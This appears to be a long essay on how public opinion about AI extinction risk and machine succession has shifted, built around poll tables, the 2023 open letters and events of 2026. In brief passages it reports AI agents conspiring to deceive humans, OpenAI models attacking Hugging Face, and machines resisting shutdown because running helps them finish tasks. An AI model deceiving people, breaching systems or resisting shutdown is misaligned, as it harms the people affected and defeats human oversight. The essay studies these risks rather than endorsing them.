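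In a reply in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, the author shared Hawking's concern and immediately turned to the films *Westworld* and *The Terminator*. He then pointed out that people already relied on machines to control air traffic and guide missiles. He warned that a mistake in converting speech to text, made worse by a bad translation, might corrupt a machine's instructions and cause harm that no person or machine intended.

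In 2015 the website Edge, which put one question a year to scientists and other thinkers, asked "What do you think about machines that think?" This gave sceptics a prominent place to answer Hawking. One of them, the evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel (2015), argued in *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm* that self-interest belongs to things that reproduce, and that computers don't mind being switched off. He thought machines might become self-interested, but only if people made them compete for electricity or other resources.

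Pagel was right to separate intelligence from the desire to survive. But a machine doesn't need that desire to resist being switched off, because it can finish almost any task more easily while it is running. Machines can also deceive people without having evolved to do so. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) recounted that by September 2026 a series of hacks had shown AI agents conspiring to deceive humans, and that OpenAI's models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July.

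Two open letters in 2023 changed the question from what might happen to what governments and companies should do about it. In March the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In its letter the institute asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", which brought the question of whether machines would succeed humans to newspaper readers. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, so journalists could no longer treat the danger as speculation by outsiders.

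Ryazanov and colleagues stopped collecting articles on 31 May 2023, so the second letter contributed almost nothing to the increase in alarm they measured. The first letter may have contributed something, but they had no way to separate its effect from that of ChatGPT.

### September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent a total of three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. Coxon also thought private companies should not be making such decisions alone. The newsletter writer Jack Hopkins, in *An Anthropic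 Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (2026), put the post's views at 104 million by the next day.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade. Hubinger added that the company was trying its best, but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Stanciuc's summary, that Anthropic "is not on a path to finding one", is stronger than what Hubinger wrote.

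Stanciuc presented the episode as a trap, in which everyone believes the danger is real but nobody stops because a less careful competitor would take the lead. This is a more useful picture than the conqueror or the god, because it leads readers to ask what would let the companies stop together. But Coxon and Hubinger were warning about human deaths, so readers who followed the story would have learned little about whether machines might deserve to take over, or whether people might lose control but survive.

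Donald Trump's response was fairly mild at first. Duster's *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (2026) reported that on 13 September he warned against slowing AI down but was not opposed to some guardrails. The next day he attacked the whole idea in a series of posts. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) quoted him calling himself "the Hoax Buster" and dismissing the idea of robots "marching into our Cities" to get rid of everyone. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

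Trump was answering calls for more oversight from Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. According to ABC News, Amodei said in his proposal for a slowdown that he feared a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Trump responded to the danger of marching robots shown in films and avoided the one Amodei had described, software breaking into computers, which had just partly happened at Hugging Face.

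Trump did ask one good question: when had the leaders of an industry ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them? The question is awkward for critics such as James O'Sullivan, who think talk of superintelligence serves the companies' interests. Trump's answer was that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and that only China was happy about it. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, noted that Trump put the warnings in the same category as climate change and the investigation into his links with Russia. Trump's adviser David Sacks had already blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". People who accept this account can dismiss the warnings without examining them, because they think they know who is behind them.

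In November Trump sounded more relaxed. He told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that the risks were manageable and that "I don't mind guardrails", so long as regulation did not leave the United States far behind China. He said, wrongly, that China had no such restrictions; it has regulated generative AI since 2023. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) treated his remarks as a sign of some openness to safeguards, but he had roughly returned to his position of 13 September, the day before the hoax posts.

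On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. News organisations reported his next sentence differently. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) said he opposed any form of "globalist regulation". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House pool reports, gave the phrase as "robust regulation", as did the headline of Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

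Someone who opposes only globalist regulation could still support strict American laws, but in the same sentence Trump also opposed "anything to control and stifle SI", which leaves less room for such laws. SI stands for super intelligence, his administration's preferred term for AI in general. This usage makes it hard for the public to tell whether an official is talking about today's chatbots or about machines far more intelligent than any human. At the same summit, the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

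### Do films and stories affect what people expect?

Journalists clearly borrow from fiction. Horvathova, in a master's thesis at the London School of Economics, examined how British news reports combine science fiction with claims that AI threatens humanity's existence. It is harder to show that fiction changes what people believe.

Fast and Horvitz's data are slight evidence against a simple link between science fiction and worry about losing control of AI. *The New York Times* associated AI with science fiction most closely in the early 1990s, but this worry became common in its coverage much later. The timing fits progress in AI better than it fits the genre's popularity in the paper.

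In a survey described by Brauner and colleagues, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal presented a British sample with eight common narratives about AI, four hopeful and four fearful. Respondents thought the benefits outweighed the concerns for only two of the eight, one of which was the hope that AI would make life easier. A quarter of respondents associated AI mainly with robots, as one would expect if films had shaped their idea of it. But the survey did not compare people who had seen films about robots with people who had not, and the association could also come from robots in toy shops and factories.

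Watching robots on screen may make people less afraid of them. In *The Hollywood Robot Syndrome* (2016), Sundar, Waddell and Jung asked 379 older adults which robots they remembered from films and other media. Those who recalled more were less anxious about robots. The result could also mean that people who already like robots watch more films about them and remember them better.

Graves-Sandriman (2026) notes in *A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse* that researchers have often found that audiences' opinions of a technology mirror the way the media frame it. This could happen because the media persuade people, or because people choose outlets they agree with. Another study, summarised by Brauner and colleagues, found that people in China who used more media saw more benefits in AI but no fewer risks. Those for whom AI mattered personally were less influenced.

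Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide who sees what. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction made people slightly more worried about it, so news stories can shift expectations a little, at least for a few minutes. A two-hour film with sympathetic characters might do more, or viewers might discount it because they know it is fiction. To find out, researchers would have to show *Ex Machina* to a randomly chosen group, show the others a film without machines, and question both groups weeks later.

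## How public opinion on advanced AI has moved since the early 2000s

When Joy, Moravec and Kurzweil argued about machine successors in 2000, pollsters asked the public almost nothing on the subject. American surveys of the time asked about computers mainly as a threat to jobs. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Trend across time* reports that the US National Science Foundation asked in eight surveys between 1983 and 2003 whether computers and factory automation would create more jobs than they eliminated. This question did not measure whether people expected robots to rule the planet by 2100.

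Later in the decade, pollsters still asked about everyday experience. A history of such polls by the Marist Poll cites a 2008 survey in which 16% of full-time workers who used a computer on the job had recently heard of automation replacing jobs at their workplace. In 2011, 22% of Americans had heard a lot about Watson, the IBM computer that won a television quiz show. Neither figure measures whether people thought machines could or should replace humanity.

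The one earlier question on AI itself dates from 1987, when the firm Cambridge Reports asked Americans whether AI would do society more good than harm. Monmouth University (2023) repeated the question in 2015 and 2023, but opinion could have risen and fallen several times between 1987 and 2015. Even in 2015, Monmouth University found that 70% of Americans had heard of artificial intelligence but only 12% had heard a lot about recent progress in machines that make decisions as people do. People asked about superintelligence in 2000 would probably have been guessing. Later figures therefore can't show what the public thought when Joy's essay appeared.

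Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gave a fuller baseline from a 2018 survey. More Americans supported developing AI than opposed it, and support was higher among men and among wealthy, educated or technologically experienced people. An overwhelming majority wanted AI and robots to be carefully managed. Although one survey can't show a trend, this one shows that Americans wanted careful management before ChatGPT was released.

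### Questions asked in the same words

Comparable opinion data on AI over long periods is rare, as Our World in Data points out, because most pollsters ask a question once and move on. Comparing answers to different questions is risky because wording can change the results even when opinion hasn't changed. In January 2023, in polls listed by AI Impacts, two pollsters asked about AI and jobs within days of each other. Monmouth found that 73% of Americans thought AI would hurt jobs and the economy, while YouGov found that 46% thought it would lead to fewer jobs. Opinion can't have moved 27 points in three days. Almost everyone in Monmouth's poll chose between "help" and "hurt", but 40% of YouGov's respondents said neither "more" nor "fewer".

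The safest evidence of change therefore comes from pollsters who repeated their own questions. Monmouth has done this, and so has Pew, which has asked every year since 2021 whether people are more concerned or more excited about AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the whole series. Quinnipiac University (2026) and Gallup (2026) have shorter ones.

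| What respondents said | Pollster and sample (US adults) | Share who said it |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do society more harm than good | Cambridge Reports; Monmouth University, 805 by phone in 2023 | 39% (1987), 41% (2023) |
| They are at least somewhat worried that intelligent machines could one day pose a risk to the human race's existence | Monmouth University, as above | 44% (2015), 55% (2023) |
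| The increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited | Pew Research Center, 10,260 in 2021, 11,201 in 2023, 3,488 in 2026 | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (2026) |
| AI will lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years | Pew Research Center, 3,488 in 2026 | 64% (2024), 71% (2026) |
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs over the next 10 years | Gallup | 73% (2025), 79% (2026) |
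| Advances in AI are likely to decrease job opportunities | Quinnipiac University | 56% (April 2025), 70% (March 2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives | Quinnipiac University | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| The government is not doing enough to regulate AI | Quinnipiac University | 69% (April 2025), 74% (March 2026) |

Only the second row is about human survival. The rise there is too large to be chance. With samples of about 805 people in both years, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly

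1.96 × √(0.25/805 + 0.25/805) ≈ 0.05, or 5 percentage points,

and the rise was 11. Over the same eight years, views of AI's effect on jobs and on the quality of life hardly moved. People had become more worried about extinction without becoming gloomier about everyday effects.

The first row changed little in 36 years, but the other answers to the question moved a good deal. The share of Americans who expected more good than harm fell from 20% in 1987 to 9% in 2023. The share who expected equal amounts of both grew most, from 29% to 46%, and fewer people had no opinion.

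### A flat average and a change by age

Pew's wording is milder than Monmouth's. Pew asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned. It randomizes the order of the first two answers so that neither gains from coming first (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 132*, 2023). The question does not distinguish worry about chatbots in schools from worry about human extinction.

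Nearly all the rise took place between 2022 and 2023, when concern jumped by 14 points. Since then the national figure has stayed between 50% and 52%, while two age groups have moved in opposite directions. From 2023 to 2026, concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. In 2021 the young were the least worried age group, and a quarter of them were more excited than concerned, compared with 11% in 2026.

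Pew found the same change in views on jobs. The share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, and Gallup found an increase from 62% to 75% in a single year among people aged 18 to 29. Workers are still less worried about their own jobs than about other people's. In Quinnipiac's surveys, the share of employed people who were at least somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete was 24% in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026.

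Americans have grown more worried about AI as they have used it more. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who had used it to research things they were curious about rose from 37% to 51%. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that use was increasing while opinions of AI worsened. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on a survey of 5,119 adults that February, found that about half used chatbots. Adults under 30 were especially likely to use AI, yet 48% of them expected it to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. These figures give little support to some developers' hope that people will stop worrying once they have tried the products.

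### Is AI moving too fast?

Four pollsters asked Americans in 2026 whether AI was moving too fast. Fox News surveyed voters, and its January result appears in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Pew, YouGov (2026) and AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed adults generally. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

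| Pollster and date (2026) | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure or no answer (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 59% | 33% | 6% | 2% |
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

The share of people who thought AI was moving too fast was nearly the same across the polls, despite slight differences in wording. The share who said "about right" varied much more, and was lowest in the two polls where many people were unsure. People without a firm view apparently choose "about right" if they have to pick an answer, while "too fast" seems to be a more settled opinion.

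How much action on AI people support depends heavily on the choices a poll gives them. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between a careful approach to manage risks and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that eight in ten chose the careful approach. Few people will oppose being careful, and the question didn't specify what that would involve.

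### The polls of autumn 2026

Pollsters asked the most detailed questions about human survival in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Trump's posts calling the danger a hoax. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for *Politico* between 13 and 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. Landymore's headline is much too strong, since someone who sees a moderate risk need not be terrified.

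Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

Both pollsters also asked how AI development should proceed. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause it because AI was already "good enough", while 31% wanted to continue because of the benefits. In the Quinnipiac poll, which offered four options, 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. Many people therefore prefer slowing down to a halt, but some of them choose a pause when slowing down isn't an option. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

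The *Statement on Superintelligence* would prohibit only superintelligence, which neither question was about. At the end of September, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligent AI, which it defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 58% opposed companies building it, nearly twice the share who wanted to stop work on "powerful AI systems" in Quinnipiac's poll. People may think of powerful AI as including the tools they already use, and few want to lose those. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 61% also expected humans to keep little or no control over superintelligence if companies built it. Of the September results, this is the closest to a public forecast of machines taking over, but it is conditional.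 A voter could hold this view and still expect that nobody will manage to build superintelligence.

Support for regulation was even broader. Quinnipiac found that 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cited a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted new regulations and thought neither the administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough.

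This support predates that autumn's alarm. In 2022, 82% of Americans told the pollster Harris that AI should be regulated. Support for particular measures is weaker. When Monmouth asked in January 2023 about a federal agency to regulate AI, modelled on the one that approves drugs, 55% were in favour and 41% against.

Americans also seem to believe the warnings more than they trust the people giving them. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet about half of those in the Politico poll thought AI leaders sincerely believed their warnings that AI could kill humanity, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. A sizable minority therefore shares James O'Sullivan's suspicion that talk of superintelligence serves the companies.

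### Why 73% and 63% measure different things

The Politico categories from "moderate" upwards add up to 63%, and Quinnipiac's total two weeks later was 73%. The full answers show why this difference does not establish that fear grew by ten points between the two polls.

| Quinnipiac University: how concerned people are that future AI could threaten human survival | | Politico: how great people think the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | |
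|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 38% | Almost certain | 17% |
| Somewhat concerned | 35% | Significant | 20% |
| Not so concerned | 14% | Moderate | 26% |
| Not concerned at all | 11% | Very small or none | 22% |
| Remainder | 2% | Remainder | 15% |

Quinnipiac measured how concerned people were, while Politico measured how large they thought the risk was. Someone who thinks there is a 2% chance that AI will kill everyone may well be very concerned, as she would be about boarding a plane with a 2% chance of crashing. But she would probably tell Politico that the risk is very small. Her honest answers would then put her in Quinnipiac's 73% but not in Politico's 63%.

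The questions describe different events, too. AI could threaten human survival without destroying humanity, just as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 threatened millions of people who survived it. Quinnipiac also asked about something that could "potentially" happen, which makes it easier to agree.

The totals also depend on which answers count as worried. Counting only the strongest answer gives 38% for Quinnipiac and 17% for Politico, which makes Quinnipiac's respondents look more than twice as worried. Counting Politico's two strongest answers gives 37%, and the difference almost disappears. There is no rule for deciding whether "somewhat concerned" matches "moderate" or "significant".

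Finally, many more people gave no clear answer to Politico. If the missing 15% were unsure, and one leaves out the remainder in both polls, the totals become

63 / 85 = 74% and 73 / 98 = 74%.

That match is partly luck, because the questions still differ, but it shows that undecided people alone could account for a ten-point gap.

Other wordings produce much lower figures. In the spring of 2026, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. The question did not name AI, so people had to think of it themselves, and "will cause" is a stronger claim than "could potentially threaten". These differences may explain the lower figure, even though concern about any technology should logically be at least as common as concern about AI alone. The belief that extinction is likely is stronger still, and *25% of voters think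 AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that 27% of registered voters held it in a poll for the magazine *The Argument*.

Monmouth's question, asked in 2015 and 2023, is the closest to Quinnipiac's. Both concern a possible threat to human existence, and both totals include people who are only somewhat worried. Monmouth's total rose from 44% to 55%, and Quinnipiac's later total was 73%. These figures don't form a single trend, because Quinnipiac is a different pollster and used "concerned", a slightly weaker word than Monmouth's "worried". Since the wordings are so close, some of the 18-point gap between the last two figures probably reflects more fear, but Monmouth would have to ask its own question again to show how much.

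### More people fear the user than the machine

When Quinnipiac University asked Americans which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were "much more worried" about misuse by people.

The question made respondents choose between two fears, so the third of Americans who chose autonomous AI may not be the only ones who fear it. When CBS News asked about that fear separately, most Americans said they worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

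Even if all of the 33% of Americans who chose autonomous AI as the greater danger were among the 73% concerned about human survival, another 40% were concerned about survival but did not choose autonomous AI. Some of them may mainly fear extinction without succession, for example in a war or a plague that someone starts with AI's help. The 73% therefore does not measure how many people fear that machines will take humanity's place.

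In YouGov's survey, 43% of people who had worked in the technology industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, almost the same share as among the public. More of them were unconcerned (51%, against 45% of the public) because fewer were unsure.

### Differences between countries

Nearly all these figures are American, but *Public Perception of AI* (Seth, 2024) reports on a survey that the manufacturer 3M commissioned in ten countries between December 2023 and January 2024, with 1,000 adults in each. Respondents in China were the most enthusiastic. Of them, 89% agreed that AI is a tool for solving problems, compared with 68% across all ten countries and 51% in France. The same share of Chinese respondents could see themselves using AI in daily life, compared with 41% in France.

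Chinese respondents were enthusiastic about AI, but China also had the highest share who thought it needed to be heavily regulated, at 90%. South Korea came next at 84%, and Germany was lowest at 71%. Chinese, South Korean, Mexican and Brazilian respondents were also the most worried about losing their jobs to AI.

Every item was a statement to agree or disagree with, so part of this pattern may reflect some people's tendency to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them. If that tendency is more common in China than in France, China will score higher on hopes, fears and regulation alike. Pollsters can check for this by asking half the sample about the opposite statement. The lists of hopes and fears had no item about machines replacing humanity, so the survey can't show whether Chinese or French people are more willing to accept that.

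Opinion outside the United States may also have moved differently. In 3M's earlier surveys, 65% of people across the countries it covered agreed in 2022 that AI was an exciting technology that affected their daily lives, and 75% agreed in 2023 that it was exciting. The 2023 statement is easier to accept because it leaves out daily life. Even so, these figures show little sign of anything like the jump in American concern during the same period.

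### A danger that few people put first

Americans who expect AI to end humanity rarely call it one of the country's main problems. *The Argument* surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 and found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. More than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters, did not name AI as a top issue.

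A July survey published by Puck (2026) produced a similar ranking. Two per cent of respondents named AI as the most important issue facing the country and 4% put it first or second, compared with 8% for crime and 6% for the environment and climate change.

Jain's headline, that these voters "don't care", goes too far. In Puck's survey only 2% put abortion first or second, but that doesn't show that Americans don't care about abortion. People with two choices tend to pick whatever is hurting them now. Many of those who expect extinction also think it likely only "someday", and some may feel that they can't do anything about it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed about the AP-NORC poll, was thinking of *The Terminator* but worried most about self-driving trucks. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said.

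Some people may also say extinction is likely without believing it as firmly as they believe their rent will go up, since their answer to a pollster has no consequences for them. AI's low ranking is reason to doubt that 27% of voters actually expect extinction, and politicians who look only at such rankings will see little to gain by acting. But both surveys came before the September warnings, and AI may have moved up the list since.

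### What could have caused the change

Monmouth's January 2023 poll recorded a rise in fear of extinction since the previous reading, eight years earlier. The two open letters of 2023 came after the poll, so they can't have caused the rise. ChatGPT, released two months before the poll, may have contributed, since 60% of respondents had heard of it or something similar. But the rise could have begun at any time between the two readings, for example after AlphaGo's victory in 2016.

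The 14-point rise in concern that Pew recorded between December 2022 and August 2023 is hard to explain. ChatGPT spread, the letters appeared and news coverage of AI multiplied during the same months, and everyone was exposed to all of this, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% to 33% over the same period. Even if all of these newly informed people had become worried, they would explain only half of the rise in concern. The rest must have come from people whose answer about how much they had heard did not change, though what they heard may have become more alarming.

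Expected job losses are a plausible reason for the later rise in concern about AI among young people. Their expectation of job losses rose over the same two years, and people starting a career have the most to lose if companies stop hiring beginners. But the two could also have risen together because people who come to dislike AI expect bad things of it in general.

Party loyalty clearly affects some answers. In Pew's surveys, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI fell from 70% in 2024, under President Biden, to 61% in February 2026, under President Trump. Among Democrats it rose from 54% to 74%. The national share rose only from 62% to 67%. People were evidently judging the president as well as the government's grasp of AI.

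Views of AI itself may now be dividing in the same way. Republicans had been more worried than Democrats since 2021, but by June 2025 the two parties were level, with 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans more concerned than excited, according to Pew's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). In YouGov's poll at the start of June 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By late September, AP-NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought so. In a poll taken a week after Trump's hoax posts, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Republicans may have followed Trump, as voters often follow their party's leader on subjects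 they know little about. But the polls that suggest this used different questions, and no one asked the same Republicans before and after the posts.

The effect of September's warnings on the wider public is also unclear. YouGov's headline describes concern as rising quickly, but the share of Quinnipiac respondents who saw AI as harmful in daily life was 55% in March and 53% in September, and the share who thought AI was moving too fast hardly changed during the year. By early March, 57% of voters in an NBC News poll already thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits, as reported by The Washington Times (2026). The warnings may have raised fear of extinction, but neither Politico nor Quinnipiac had an earlier result from a question worded the same way as its September one.

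Most pollsters question a new sample each time, so they can measure the net change in opinion but not how many people changed their minds in each direction. Following the same people over time would show both. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports answers to the same core questions from the center's standing panel in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, with about 1,300 adults each time. A third round could show whether people who followed the September news became more worried than those who didn't. It couldn't prove that the news caused the difference, because people who were already growing anxious about AI would have been more likely to read it.

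## What people think of machine heirs, and how insiders differ

Pollsters have mostly asked what people fear from AI, and hardly ever what they would want if it worked as its makers hope. In November 2026, Blue Rose Research, an American firm that polls mostly for Democrats, asked just over 2,000 adults about futures that AI companies describe as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports the answers.

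| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| They oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| They want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| They have a negative view of a future run by AI | 67% |
| They oppose a world without work | 65% |
| They reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| They would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| They want no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all | 45% |

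Most Americans evidently dislike the idea of a handover. But while 59% rejected living under superintelligent AI, only 45% wanted none to exist, so at least 14% rejected its rule without saying it shouldn't exist. Some may have been unsure. Others may want AI to remain a tool, as former congressman Brad Carson does.

Teslo called the results a rejection of "AI gone right", but they support that reading only if respondents believed the AI would govern well. Someone who hears "run by superintelligent AI" may picture a tyrant. A pollster could test this by telling a random half of the sample that the AI governs wisely and that people live well under it. If that half rejected the arrangement as often as the other half, Teslo would be right that people object to losing control and not just to the risk of bad government.

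The button question leaves out the option of slowing down, which Americans preferred to stopping when CBS News asked in September. The 58% therefore probably includes many people who would have chosen to slow down instead.

Blue Rose Research has also drawn criticism for an earlier report, *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026). According to *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), a critique by the technology think tank ITIF, the report's last slide showed that the firm was looking for the rhetoric about AI that most "increases support for Democrats". That is a good reason to compare the November results with other surveys, but not to dismiss them. Researchers with different aims have found similar results, at least on legal rights.

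### A world without work

Of the respondents, 65% opposed a world without work, 20% welcomed it and 15% were unsure. Those opposed might have been thinking of lost wages or of lost purpose. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* describes an earlier Blue Rose poll of 12,000 Americans that helps to separate these two concerns. Its respondents imagined that robots and AI did almost all paid work. The most popular view on ownership was that every citizen should own an equal share of the machines, so people did care about the money. But they also preferred a guaranteed job to a guaranteed income. Young people and non-voters were more attracted than others to a life spent on their own interests, but even among them fewer than 30% thought it a good thing.

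Rainie and Anderson (2026) report in *Human Purpose in Peril* that 64% of respondents to their May survey agreed that AI would undermine people's sense of purpose and meaning "by replacing human beings in most tasks". The other 36% chose a statement that AI would help people find greater purpose by freeing them from "most routine tasks". The two statements describe different events, since a person can be glad to lose routine tasks and still dread losing most of the rest. The question also had no middle option, so the 64% includes people who barely leaned that way.

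These answers are a problem for Richard Sutton, who offered humanity a comfortable retirement. Many people look forward to retiring, but the retirement they have in mind follows a working life, in a society where others still need to work. Nobody has much experience of a society where everyone retires at once, so people may be wrong about how much they would dislike it.

### Respect without power

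The longest record of moral concern for machines is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The Sentience Institute, a non-profit that wants people to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings, has put the same 86 questions to five separate samples of American adults. It surveyed 1,232 people in late 2021 and 1,344 in November 2026. The figures in the table come from the Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026), except the 2021 result on a ban, which comes from Pauketat, Ladak and Manoli (2024).

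| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People should treat sentient AIs with respect | 75% | 64% |
| Support welfare standards to protect sentient AIs | 59% | 51% |
| Support a global ban on developing sentience in AI | 58% | 69% |
| Think some current AIs are sentient | 18% | 17% |

With samples of this size, chance alone would rarely move a figure by more than four points, so the first three changes are real. The last row shows that few people believed sentient machines existed in the first place, so a loss of that belief does not explain why people became less sympathetic to them.

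Fear is a likelier cause. Gault (2026) reported in *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* that the share who expected sentient machines to be harmful rose from 69% to 82%. The survey covers harm to the respondent, to Americans and to future people, and this figure probably refers to future people. Fear rose as sympathy fell over the same five years, but each wave had new respondents, so the survey can't show whether the people who became frightened were the ones who lost sympathy. The institute presumably wanted sympathy to grow, so there is less reason to suspect it of slanting the result.

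Support for a ban also depends on the survey setting. In 2023, 61.5% of respondents in the main survey backed a ban on sentient AI, compared with 69.5% in a supplementary survey that year. Support in the main survey had risen four points since 2021, but comparing the 2021 figure with the supplementary survey would make the rise look like 12 points.

In 2026, 85% wanted AI to be subservient to humans. At least 49% of respondents must therefore have wanted both respect and subservience:

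64% + 85% − 100% = 49%

Only 31% supported legal rights for AI, and 37% thought AI belonged in the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests people ought to consider.

People can consistently want to respect machines and keep them subordinate. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between a moral subject, whose welfare matters, and a moral agent, who can reason about right and wrong and take responsibility. A baby is a moral subject but not a moral agent, so people go to great lengths to protect it from pain but don't let it vote. If a machine can suffer, people have a reason not to torment it. Before giving it power, they also need to know that it will use the power well and that they can take the power back.

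An older survey shows the same distinction. *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence* (2021) reports how 1,061 American adults judged the legal position of sentient AI and eight other groups, including animals, corporations and people in the far future. Respondents wanted stronger legal protection for sentient AI than for corporations. But only about a third would ever let it count as a legal person or bring a lawsuit, the lowest share for any group, corporations included.

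Successionists who compare machines to children reply that babies grow up and parents then have to let go. But a grown child gets one vote among millions, while a machine that can copy itself could soon outnumber human voters, so giving each copy equal rights might amount to handing machines control. Fernandez and colleagues list human disempowerment among the dangers if society comes to believe that AI is conscious, but they think the worst case is a society that wrongly believes AI is not conscious, because it could cause enormous suffering without noticing. Someone who takes both dangers seriously has a good reason to support a ban on sentient AI, because not building it would avoid both.

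Attitudes may soften as people spend more time with machines. Jacy Reese Anthis, who co-founded the Sentience Institute, told Gault that some people already have AI friends or romantic partners. He expects a growing divide between people who want to develop alongside AI and people who flatly oppose it. So far, average opinion has moved towards opposition, even as use of AI has grown enormously.

### Fifteen thousand volunteers

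In 2017 the physicist Max Tegmark asked almost exactly the question at issue, but his respondents chose to take part and weren't a representative sample of the public. He invited readers of his book *Life 3.0*, and anyone else who was interested, to take a survey on the Future of Life Institute's website. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) gives the first 14,866 responses. Participants said whether they wanted superintelligence, who should control it and whether they would want an AI helper to be conscious. They also chose among twelve futures from the book. In one, "Descendants", AIs replace humans but give them a graceful exit, and people regard the machines as worthy heirs.

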